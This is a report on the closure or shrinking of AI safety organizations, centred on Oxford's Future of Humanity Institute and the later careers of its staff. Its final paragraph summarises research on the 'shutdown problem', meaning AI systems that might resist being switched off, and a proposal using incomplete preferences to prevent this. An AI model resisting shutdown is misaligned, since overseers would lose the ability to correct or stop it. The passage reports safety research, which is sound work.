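# Closures and contractions of AI safety organizations and what became of their researchers

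## What counts as a closure or contraction, and how common are they?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, either because it pursues aims its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. AI governance is the study of the laws, standards and institutions that could contain the same dangers. One participant recalls that at most thirty people worked on the extreme risks of AI in 2015. By September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety and governance, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). Most of the organizations that employed the technical researchers in this group did not exist in 2020.

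The best-known closure is that of the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 and which shut in April 2024. Other AI safety organizations ran out of grants, gave up research for other work, or lost their researchers one by one. Whether the researchers stayed in the field depended partly on who had been paying them.

### Who pays AI safety researchers

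University institutes employ most of their researchers on fixed-term contracts. The university is the legal employer, but outside grants fund the contracts, which usually end when the grants do. A university can therefore close an institute without dismissing anyone by letting the contracts expire. Oxford did this with the Future of Humanity Institute's last staff, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. A separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, exists largely to work around the obstacles of university administration. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* (2026) reports that it handles research expenses for 26 groups and pays living stipends to some researchers.

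Independent nonprofits rely on grants that typically last one or two years. Some of the smallest never incorporate and instead use fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit holds their money and handles legal administration. AI companies pay their safety teams out of revenue and investors' money, so those jobs depend on management, which can reassign a team, dissolve it or stop replacing people who leave. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are publicly funded, so their staff are exposed to spending reviews and changes of government.

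Nonprofits have the most technical research posts of the four groups. Sorting McAleese's table by employer gives roughly 250 full-time posts at nonprofits, 160 at companies, 135 in university groups and 50 in government bodies, though a few organizations could fit in either of two groups.

Those nonprofits depend on very few funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the second largest, and the Long-Term Future Fund has been a smaller source. Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and a science programme of Eric and Wendy Schmidt also give to the field.

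A single funder's refusal can end an organization. Suppose a nonprofit of eight people spends $1.6 million a year, receives $1 million of that from its main funder, and has $800,000 in the bank. If the main funder declines to renew, the nonprofit will spend $1 million a year more than it receives and run out of money in under ten months. The director has to replace the $1 million from smaller funders, who may take the refusal as a judgment on the work. Staff can see the money running out too, and those with the best prospects leave first, which weakens the next application. Small organizations are more vulnerable because they have too few staff to halve the payroll and carry on. More than half of the technical organizations in McAleese's table have five or fewer full-time staff.

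Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine-learning professionals into safety research, announced in 2025 that it was closing for lack of money. Over its last year it had applied to every major funder of such work and several minor ones. It had held one-on-one calls with 311 professionals since December 2023, and 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. A commenter on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, a post about an older group that helped newcomers, attributed that group's closure entirely to lack of funding. The commenter added that an organization is hard to restart because unpaid people "tend to quit and move on". This is one outsider's account, and another commenter had asked about causes other than funding.

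### Closure, contraction and the cases between

A closure, such as Arkose's, is the end of an organization as a legal or administrative body that employs people. A contraction is a lasting fall in an organization's research staff. A hiring freeze, like the one Oxford imposed on the Future of Humanity Institute from 2020, can cause a contraction because the organization survives but doesn't replace people who leave. An organization can also disband a team while continuing to operate, as OpenAI did with its "superalignment" team in 2024. Departures can have much the same effect without any announcement. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, had left by August 2024.

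Mergers and changes of mission resemble closures but need separate treatment. In a merger, a group's name may disappear while its jobs continue, as when Google combined its Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023. In a change of mission, the organization survives but its research jobs may not. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest technical AI safety organization, turned mainly to policy and public outreach in 2024.

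In a spin-out, a team leaves its host and continues as a separate organization. Ought, a nonprofit that worked on using AI to scale up good reasoning, spun out its research assistant Elicit in September 2023, selling its intellectual property to the new company and transferring most of its staff there. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* treats this as donors' money turning into a private business. A commenter who knows Elicit's founders replied that Ought had spent about $10 million over its life, got about $8 million back from selling its Elicit shares, and can now spend that on its charitable purpose. On either view, the researchers kept their colleagues and project but changed employer.

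A displaced researcher is someone who lost their post, or left during a freeze or wind-down, because their organization or team was closing or shrinking. Someone who resigns from a healthy institute for a better offer does not count. Departures during a freeze are harder to judge, since some of those people would have left anyway.

The researchers' outcomes fall under five headings. Ana, an invented example, spent four years at a university institute on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to be a reasoning, goal-directed agent. Its practitioners pursue it as groundwork for aligning AI. Ana's contract lapses when the institute closes.

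| Destination | Ana's next job |
|---|---|
| Same agenda | She continues her agent foundations work at a nonprofit |
| Same field | She tests new models for dangerous abilities at a government institute |
| Adjacent | She takes a lectureship in general philosophy, moves to biosecurity, or trains commercial models at an AI company |
| Left | She becomes an actuary |
| Unknown | Her staff page disappears and no reliable trace replaces it |

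If Ana joins an AI company, her employer's name alone isn't enough to classify the move. A job on the company's alignment team counts as the same field, while a job improving its coding product counts as adjacent. Some people in AI safety would object to the second label because they think faster AI development makes the danger worse, but "adjacent" describes only how close the new work is to the old, not whether it helps. People who leave a field tend to stop publishing in it and stop updating their profiles, so the researchers listed as unknown probably include a higher share of leavers than those who were traced. Dividing the unknowns among the other categories in proportion to the traced researchers would therefore probably overstate how many stayed in the field.

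### How many organizations, and how many have closed

McAleese made the most detailed public count of AI safety organizations and their staff. He used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published output. He counted staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time people count as one. His technical list had 70 organizations with 629 FTEs, and 67 of those organizations, with 604 FTEs, were active in 2025. His non-technical list, which covered policy, governance and advocacy, had 49 organizations with 500 FTEs. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

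An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with the number of organizations growing 24% a year and FTEs growing 21%. The reported growth of about 30% a year on the non-technical side comes from a straight-line fit. A straight line has no constant percentage growth rate, so the 30% can only be a rough average.

In the comments, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the analysis counts only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and so misses academics who do the same work under another name. He also said that Chinese institutes were largely absent, and that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed in the table. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the table overcounted that centre, listing 25 FTEs when perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance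 of very advanced AI. Another reader thought the curves were already flattening in 2025. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, before all of the year's new organizations were visible. He accepted that his total is only a proxy for the size of the field. The table seems to overcount some groups and undercount others, but the missing academics and Chinese groups suggest that the total is too low.

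For contractions, the more important flaw is that the growth model assigns each organization its present headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, with 30 safety FTEs in the table, is therefore also counted as having 30 in 2010, the year it began. An organization that fell from twenty researchers to ten would appear to have had ten throughout, so the curves don't show hiring freezes, layoffs or unreplaced departures.

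The technical table records three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Alignment Research Group at New York University. They account for 25 FTEs, or 4% of the total. Only the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford, clearly closed in the strict sense. The non-technical table lists MIRI as an advocacy organization founded in 2024 with five FTEs, so its "closure" is a change of mission. The New York group was still listed as active in another directory, the AISafety.com map, in March 2026.

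The true share is probably higher than three in seventy. Organizations with working websites and recent output are easier to find in a 2025 search than ones that folded in 2021. The tables omit Arkose and AI Safety Support but include comparable training and support organizations. The non-technical table has no column for closures, and it omits the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that shut down.

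Even if the true number of closures were several times higher, new organizations would have outnumbered them. The same table lists fifteen technical organizations that began in 2024, against the three it marks as closing. Growth of 21% a year to reach 604 FTEs implies about 100 additional posts in the last year of the series. That is four times the 25 posts attached to the three closures, so displaced researchers were looking for work in an expanding market. These figures don't show whether the new jobs suited them. For example, several of the new organizations work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and have limited use for a philosopher.

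### The graveyard and the newer counts

The AISafety.com map is a visual directory of the field that keeps discontinued projects in a section called the graveyard. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the announcement of the current version, gives no total for that section. Any total would need sorting before it could serve as a closure count, because many of the map's sixteen categories cover projects that employ no researchers. In late March 2026 the map had about 310 live listings. Fewer than 60 had technical research as their first category. Adding governance, strategy, forecasting and the AI companies brings the figure to about 125, or two in five. The rest included blogs, podcasts, courses, funders and shared offices. If the graveyard has a similar mix, most of its entries never employed a researcher. The share that did could be even lower than two in five, since a newsletter is easier to abandon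 than an institute.

The graveyard also leaves out a good deal. *AI Safety World* set out the rules for an earlier version of the map, which admitted only entries that aimed to reduce existential risk from AI, had produced at least one output and were still active. The rules generally grouped individuals under their organizations. A project that ended before producing anything would not normally have qualified, and a team that closed inside a surviving company has no entry of its own. Robertson, writing for the site, described its maintenance as "largely ad hoc" until the team began scheduled sweeps of each database. Some entries are still out of date. In March 2026 the map listed Ought among active research organizations, two and a half years after most of its staff had moved to Elicit.

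A newer and more thorough count comes from MATS, a Berkeley programme that trains AI safety researchers, which paid a contractor in spring 2026 to estimate the headcount and annual spending of every organization in the field. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describes the obstacles to counting but leaves the totals to a formal report from MATS. One funder was listed in senior positions at four organizations, so adding up their staff lists would have counted him four times. A fellowship for teenagers devoted perhaps 10–25% of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as climate and global health. Contractors, including the one who did this count, did not appear on any organization's staff list.

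Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated in March 2026 that the people focused on safety at the companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, well above the 85 technical FTEs that McAleese attributed to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The gap may reflect hiring or a broader definition of safety work.

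These are all counts of posts at a given moment, so they don't show how people moved between posts. The closest thing to a record of those moves is AI Watch, a public database of who has held which position in AI safety. It links Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell to seven organizations each. But its last update was in June 2024, and most of its positions have no known end date. Finding out where displaced researchers went therefore requires tracing each one through staff pages, personal sites and the affiliations on their later papers.

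## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute after years of friction between the institute and the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. Unlike Arkose, the institute still had money, and a large part of its biggest grant went unspent. But from 2020 it could not freely hire or raise funds, and its staff shrank as contracts ended.

Most of the public record comes from the institute's side of the dispute, including most of what is known about what the faculty wanted. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, and the journalist Tom Ough interviewed many of its former staff. The chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a short general statement.

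### Growth to about 40 staff

In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest donation it had ever received. A small part funded Bostrom's institute for three years. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. They first worked on the ethics of human enhancement (using technology to improve human minds and bodies), and increasingly on catastrophes that could end civilization. They sometimes took on less relevant topics because money was short, and they felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize. The institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

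Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, attracted much larger donations. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what the institute's main early backers (Martin's school at Oxford, the reinsurer Amlin and some private donors) had given in its first decade. According to Sandberg, the donation behind that grant was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received.

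The institute set up teams on AI governance and biosecurity, scholarships for doctoral students, and a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to explore. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, including administrators, and desks filled every usable corner of its offices.

The faculty's administration was already struggling with its workload. Sandberg attributes the unspent money partly to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and partly to the freezes that followed. He also describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

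### How the freeze emptied the institute

In late 2020 the institute learned that it could no longer hire or raise funds. Sandberg says the faculty imposed both freezes, while *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) attributes the hiring freeze to the university. Oxford occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze for short periods after negotiations, but never lifted it permanently.

A long hiring freeze threatened the institute more than it would many employers, because the institute deliberately gave its researchers contracts of two or three years rather than permanent jobs. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not work out. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired were offered an extension when their first contract ended. The institute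 therefore had to recruit constantly to stay the same size.

Suppose an institute has 40 people on first contracts lasting two and a half years, with end dates spread evenly, so that sixteen contracts end each year. If the director extends 30% of them, about eleven people leave each year, and the institute must recruit eleven more to stay the same size. If it can't recruit anyone, only twelve of the original 40 remain after two and a half years, even though the director has laid nobody off.

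The real institute differed from this example in ways that could have made it lose staff more slowly or more quickly. Several senior researchers had been there for a decade or more, and a director who cannot replace people has good reason to extend more contracts. But some staff will leave before their contracts end if they see colleagues going and not being replaced. Sandberg's estimate is also a recollection, and he does not say which years it covers. But he wrote in a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

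By June 2022, headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, according to Ough, who gives no figure for either year. Part of the fall came from expiring contracts, and part came from the departure of the institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance and left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration, so both losses stemmed from the same dispute.

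FHI's administrative staff shrank too. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator on loan, who covered a fraction of her hours. That year the institute also lost the ability to update its own website. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it "felt like FHI was dying a slow death".

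In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts. Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker interrupted him at his desk to say he would need to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The farewell statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website gives the same sequence of freeze, non-renewal and closure, and blames "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

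### The failed rescues

The institute's leaders first tried to gain more independence within Oxford by asking Open Philanthropy, their biggest donor, to make the case to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. It meant using a funder to bypass the faculty, which still controlled the institute's hiring.

Senior staff later discussed splitting Bostrom's job so that he would continue to direct the research while a chief executive took over management, presumably including relations with the university. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, and held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. Staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the physics plan, but Ough does not confirm this.

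The remaining option was to leave Oxford, as the AI governance team had done, but staff were reluctant because they valued their association with the university. Bostrom later told Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The institute was then at or near its largest size and could have moved as a functioning group. By 2023, most of the people who would have made a new organization worth starting had left.

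Bostrom was also unavailable for much of 2023. That January he published, with an apology, an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had heard that a critic was about to release it. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or working for the institute. His staff asked the university what would happen to them. According to Ough's sources, it refused to discuss this with anyone but Bostrom, the director, who was not allowed to take part. The investigation ended in August 2023, when a university representative told Bostrom that Oxford did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. He returned to work a few months before the faculty decided not to renew the contracts.

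### Was the faculty to blame?

Sandberg's report describes the institute's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom told Ough that the faculty saw hiring as finding someone to teach ancient philosophy for forty years and then replacing them with another such person, whereas his research agenda was meant to change. He also described new rules and procedures, introduced around 2019 and 2020, as "sand into the gears". Several former staff said that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018.

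The best evidence that the bureaucracy did harm comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, had led a forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to warn countries about a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. The university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

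This shows that Oxford was a poor host for urgent work, but not that the faculty meant to destroy the institute. Every former staff member Ough interviewed for his article believed that the freezes were designed to throttle it. They may be right, but the faculty might also have stopped the institute from hiring only because it could not cope with the paperwork of a fast-growing group. No published document from the faculty settles the question.

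In his personal post, Sandberg gives a less hostile explanation. He compares Oxford to a coral reef, full of nooks where odd fish can hide, and the institute to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". A group of four could do unusual things without troubling anyone, but a group of 40 with £13.3 million needed contracts, visas, offices and accounts from administrators whose main job was to run a philosophy faculty.

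### Or did the institute neglect its host?

Some former insiders place much more of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run it for four years from 2011, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He recalled that when he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the man monthly and found that the institute could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process or told the right person in advance. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left long before the freeze, and he accepts that relations may later have become too bad for this approach to work.

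The known offences were minor. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without completing risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. None of these would justify closing a research institute, but each created extra work for administrators who also had to process its grants and appointments.

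Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. He sent the letter to Bostrom, the staff and some allies, and someone else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

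Sandberg concedes much of this, despite his complaints about the faculty. He writes in his report that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics", made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept the informal structure of a small group for too long. These admissions are more credible because Sandberg was a loyal member with good reason to blame the university. They also fit how Bostrom ran the institute. He tried to shield his researchers from university business so that they could think, and by all accounts he spent little time on relations with the faculty himself.

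Staff at the institute knew of the danger. One veteran told Ough that in a 2019 brainstorming exercise, staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested administrative trouble, and some named a hiring freeze. The document seems to have had little effect, and staff were still shocked when the freeze came the following year.

Both accounts could be true. The faculty could have been slow and rigid, and the institute could have made things worse by treating each rule as an obstacle. The two sides differ on whether better behaviour would have saved it. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions in the same faculty and building, provides a partial test. It outlasted Bostrom's institute, though it too has since closed, so the faculty could evidently tolerate a group interested in humanity's long-term future. But Ough describes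 the Global Priorities Institute as "more academically legible", so it may have fared better because of the kind of research it did rather than because its staff were better at paperwork.

### A disagreement about good research

Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty measured success by well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute measured it by "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute often tried to start work on a neglected topic and then hand it to others, which might mean writing a policy report or founding a new organization. A philosopher judging a colleague for promotion would give little credit for either.

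Open Philanthropy's unrestricted funding made this disagreement worse. In its early years the institute had depended on academic grants, so it had to produce work that academics respected. The new funding freed it to follow its own priorities, but the faculty now hosted a large group whose output it had less reason to value. An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

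The institute and the faculty also clashed over whom to hire. Sandberg says it was "nearly impossible" to appoint a senior researcher from outside philosophy, and that the faculty's insistence on conventional academic credentials blocked other candidates. This was a constant problem because the institute employed more non-philosophers than philosophers.

Some of the doubts about quality came from inside the institute. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of its work was poor and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She objected in particular that it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers instead of studying the institutions that produce them. It is unknown whether the faculty shared her criticisms.

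### The 1996 email

Bostrom's old email did not cause the institute's decline, though many outsiders connected it with the closure, which came fifteen months after he published it. The freeze began more than two years before the controversy, and headcount was back at its 2017 level seven months before it. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a forum thread about the closure, had advised an earlier review of the institute's position within Oxford and described relations at the time of that review as "already highly dysfunctional".

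Bostrom told Ough that when he asked the university whether the email had influenced its decision to close the institute, it said no. Oxford has not contradicted him. But the university's answer is weak evidence by itself, because a university would have legal and diplomatic reasons to give it even if it were false. The email could still have mattered at the end. It damaged the institute's reputation shortly after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to similar causes, and it removed the director when the institute most needed someone to negotiate for it. An institute with a full staff and friends in the faculty might have survived the scandal.

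### What Oxford said

In its public statement, Oxford says that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that it decided to close the institute after such consideration. It acknowledges the institute's "important contribution" to an emerging field and says that researchers elsewhere in the university are likely to continue this work. The statement does not mention the freeze, who made the decision, what alternatives they considered, or why the institute could not move to another part of the university.

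Bostrom says the university privately gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. This fits Sandberg's description of a faculty with too few administrators to process new hires. But by late 2023 the institute was a fraction of its former size and needed far less administration than in 2019. Oxford has not said why the burden had become too great by then, or whether the institute's own money could have paid for more administrators.

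Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy, with an entirely new staff. It promised "big-picture thinking" about a future in which AI helps people to flourish. Ough assumes the university designed the lab as a replacement, but Oxford has not said so. Still, the faculty was willing to take on a new group working on the future of AI, so it probably objected to how Bostrom's institute worked rather than to its subject.

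## Where did the staff of Oxford's two closed institutes go?

All displaced Future of Humanity Institute staff whose later work is on record still work on AI safety, AI governance or humanity's long-term future. The largest group left together in 2021 and founded an independent organization that is now bigger than the institute ever was. Much less is known about the institute's junior and administrative staff, or about the researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, which closed in July 2025.

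### Leavers before the freeze

People left the Future of Humanity Institute throughout its life because it extended fewer than a third of first contracts. Those who left before late 2020 were not displaced, but their next jobs show where staff tended to go in ordinary times.

Several stayed in the field. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former administrator who later criticized the institute as uncooperative, became founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jan Leike helped create the method of training language models on human judgments of their answers. He went on to head alignment research at OpenAI and by 2024 had moved to its competitor Anthropic, according to Ough. Others returned to ordinary academic jobs. The Future of Humanity Institute's page on former members lists a philosopher who left for a senior lectureship at Cardiff University.

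These people are remembered partly because they did well. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives a fairer sample because it covers a whole cohort of the Research Scholars Programme, the ten scholars who left in autumn 2020, just before the freeze. Eight of them agreed to publish their plans. Carina Prunkl took a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, which counts as the same field. Ashwin Acharya became a research analyst at a centre on emerging technology and began a part-time master's degree in security studies, which is probably adjacent. Cassidy Nelson stayed at the institute as acting co-lead of its biosecurity team while she finished her doctorate.

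The Future of Humanity Institute had never expected all its scholars to remain researchers. Its programme description, *Research Scholars Programme*, calls research posts "a natural next step" but also recommends grant-making and community-building. Some scholars who left later would therefore have moved to adjacent work even if the institute had survived.

### The team that left together

Allan Dafoe joined the institute in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. Few people studied AI governance at the time, and Dafoe's 2018 research agenda was the first on the subject. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities for the program, correcting several common misconceptions about the country's competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a commitment by AI companies to share extraordinary profits widely.

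In 2021, within about a year of the freeze, the programme's staff left Oxford together and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The team already had its own leader, research agenda and name, so it could continue the same work under a new employer. Researchers who leave one at a time have to find an employer that wants their particular subject, and often have to give up their colleagues. Unlike the rest of the institute, the governance team avoided both problems by leaving while it was still intact.

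GovAI is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary, and no university controls its hiring. Its staff page, *Team*, listed 60 people in November 2026, compared with about 40 at the Future of Humanity Institute's peak. Of the 60, 27 held research posts, including 14 research scholars. Another six worked on recruitment, which had become almost impossible at Oxford.

Few of the original team remain. A photograph of the programme around its launch shows nine people, including Bostrom and Tanya Singh, who worked for the institute as a whole. Of the other seven:

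- Ben Garfinkel is GovAI's executive director.
- Dafoe was GovAI's director and now leads work on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind.
- Jade Leung helped to found and lead GovAI and has also worked for OpenAI. She is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI.
- Baobao Zhang is an associate professor of political science at Syracuse University.
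- Carrick Flynn, Roxanne Heston and Laura Pomarius do not appear among GovAI's staff, affiliates or board members.

Three of the seven therefore still work in AI governance, and Zhang is still connected to it as a GovAI affiliate. The other three count as unknown. Seven people is a very small sample, but the photograph was taken before anyone could know which of them would become prominent, so it's less biased than a list of successful alumni.

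GovAI also keeps former members of the institute in touch. GovAI's affiliates include Eric Drexler and Lewis Hammond, who belonged to other parts of the institute. Its board includes Ding, now an assistant professor at George Washington University, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

### Those who left during the freeze or stayed to the end

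The remaining staff left one by one, some for reasons besides the freeze. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 over how Bostrom ran the institute. Another researcher, who arrived in October 2021, went part-time after a few months and later resigned, both to work for an organization with a clearer strategy and to end their association with the institute. Both researchers might have left even if the faculty had lifted the freeze.

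Bostrom's next employer, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, became a registered company in August 2023, eight months before his old one closed. (Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-run prospects.) Its director was Toby Newberry, who had spent several years at the two Oxford institutes and gave his occupation as chief of staff. In a short biography, Bostrom calls himself the initiative's founder and principal researcher. His website's *Media resources and contact information* now lists him as Director of Research.

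Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, stayed at Oxford and moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Sandberg joined the newly founded Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and kept writing a long book about the physical limits of advanced civilizations. Hammond is now research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation and is still a doctoral student at Oxford.

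Ough reports that Stuart Armstrong, one of the institute's first technical AI safety researchers, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Ough names no later employer for Owain Evans, who worked on the truthfulness of language models, or for Jan Kulveit, but both have continued to publish alignment research. Robert Long, who led the institute's work on digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious or have interests of their own), was first author on the 2024 paper *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*.

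The table covers eighteen people who left during the freeze or at the closure, including four from the governance team. The jobs dated 2024 come mainly from Ough's article, and those dated 2026 from GovAI's staff page and Bostrom's website.

| Person | Left | Latest known work | As of | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | 2021 | Executive director, GovAI | 2026 | Same agenda |
| Markus Anderljung | 2021 | Principal researcher, GovAI | 2026 | Same agenda |
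| Allan Dafoe | 2021 | Strategy and governance, Google DeepMind | 2026 | Same field |
| Jade Leung | 2021 | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | Same field |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | August 2021 | No later post on record | – | Unknown |
| Tanya Singh (operations) | June 2022 | No later post on record | – | Unknown |
| Jan Kulveit | 2023 | Alignment research | 2025 | Same field |
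| Owain Evans | Not dated | Alignment research | 2025 | Same field |
| Robert Long | Not dated | Research on AI welfare | 2024 | Same agenda |
| Stuart Armstrong | Not dated | Co-founder of an AI safety company | 2024 | Same field |
| Eric Drexler | Not dated | Senior research fellow, RAND Europe | 2026 | Same agenda |
| Toby Newberry (operations) | Not dated | Director, Macrostrategy Research Initiative | 2024 | Same agenda |
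| Cassidy Nelson (biosecurity) | Not dated | No later post on record | – | Unknown |
| Gregory Lewis (biosecurity) | Not dated | No later post on record | – | Unknown |
| Lewis Hammond | April 2024 | Research director, Cooperative AI Foundation | 2026 | Same field |
| Toby Ord | April 2024 | AI governance, Oxford Martin School | 2024 | Same field |
| Anders Sandberg | April 2024 | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research | 2024 | Same agenda |
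| Nick Bostrom | April 2024 | Director of research, Macrostrategy Research Initiative | 2026 | Same agenda |

Of the eighteen people in the table, seven kept the same agenda, seven stayed in the same field, and four are unknown. None is known to have moved to adjacent work or left the field. The line between the first two groups is a matter of judgment. Drexler had long studied how AI could provide useful services without becoming a single agent with its own goals, and Ough describes him as continuing to work on AI governance and strategy, so he counts as having kept the same agenda. Ord had written about many kinds of catastrophe and now concentrates on AI, so he counts as having stayed in the same field.

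These results may not hold for the whole staff. Fourteen of the 40 or so people who worked at the institute at its peak are known to have stayed in the field, so the share who stayed could be anywhere from about 35%, if everyone else left, to 100%, if no one did. Sandberg writes that the junior researchers "have gone on to great things", and Ough says that alumni work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Both knew or interviewed many of these people, so their impressions are some evidence, but neither gives a list that would narrow the range.

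The biosecurity team is especially hard to classify. It advised governments during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Nelson and Lewis helped write a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published. Sandberg's history doesn't cover their careers after the institute. The five categories would also fit them poorly, because biosecurity is adjacent to AI safety, but someone who had always worked on biosecurity would be continuing the same agenda.

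### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 to study how people who want to do the most good should choose among causes. It worked more like a conventional academic department than the Future of Humanity Institute, its neighbour in the faculty. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists published in their disciplines' journals, and it ran workshops, memorial lectures and a summer programme for young researchers. It also kept hiring after the Future of Humanity Institute no longer could.

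The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, according to its website, which does not explain the decision. The institute says that interested researchers will continue much of the work, and it invites readers to sign up for news of any successor.

Lack of money is one possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for the institute's operating costs, on top of support it had given in February 2023. The institute therefore had a major funder until shortly before it closed, though it may have failed to secure money for the following years. Eva Vivalt, its second director, had acknowledged that funding was less plentiful than before, but said that Open Philanthropy wasn't the institute's only funder and that the institute had cut back one expensive fellowship mainly because running it took so much of the researchers'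 time.

The institute's director, Vivalt, had also resigned for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director. By then, she said, most of the economics and psychology research the institute encouraged was happening at other universities, which she took as a sign that the subject had matured. She was defending the institute's strategy, not proposing to close it, though an institute that has succeeded in spreading its subject may have less reason to exist. There is no public evidence that the faculty restricted the institute as it had restricted Bostrom's.

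### What its AI researchers were doing

Six of the institute's researchers worked on AI risk, digital minds, or both. Their last publications show what research they would have needed a new employer to support.

Elliott Thornley studied the "shutdown problem", which is how to design an AI system that does useful work but never resists being switched off. He proposed giving the system incomplete preferences. It would prefer some outcomes to others if it ran for the same length of time in both, but would have no preference between outcomes in which it ran for different lengths of time. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown. Thornley published the philosophical argument in *Philosophical Studies* and worked with co-authors on training agents to behave this way.

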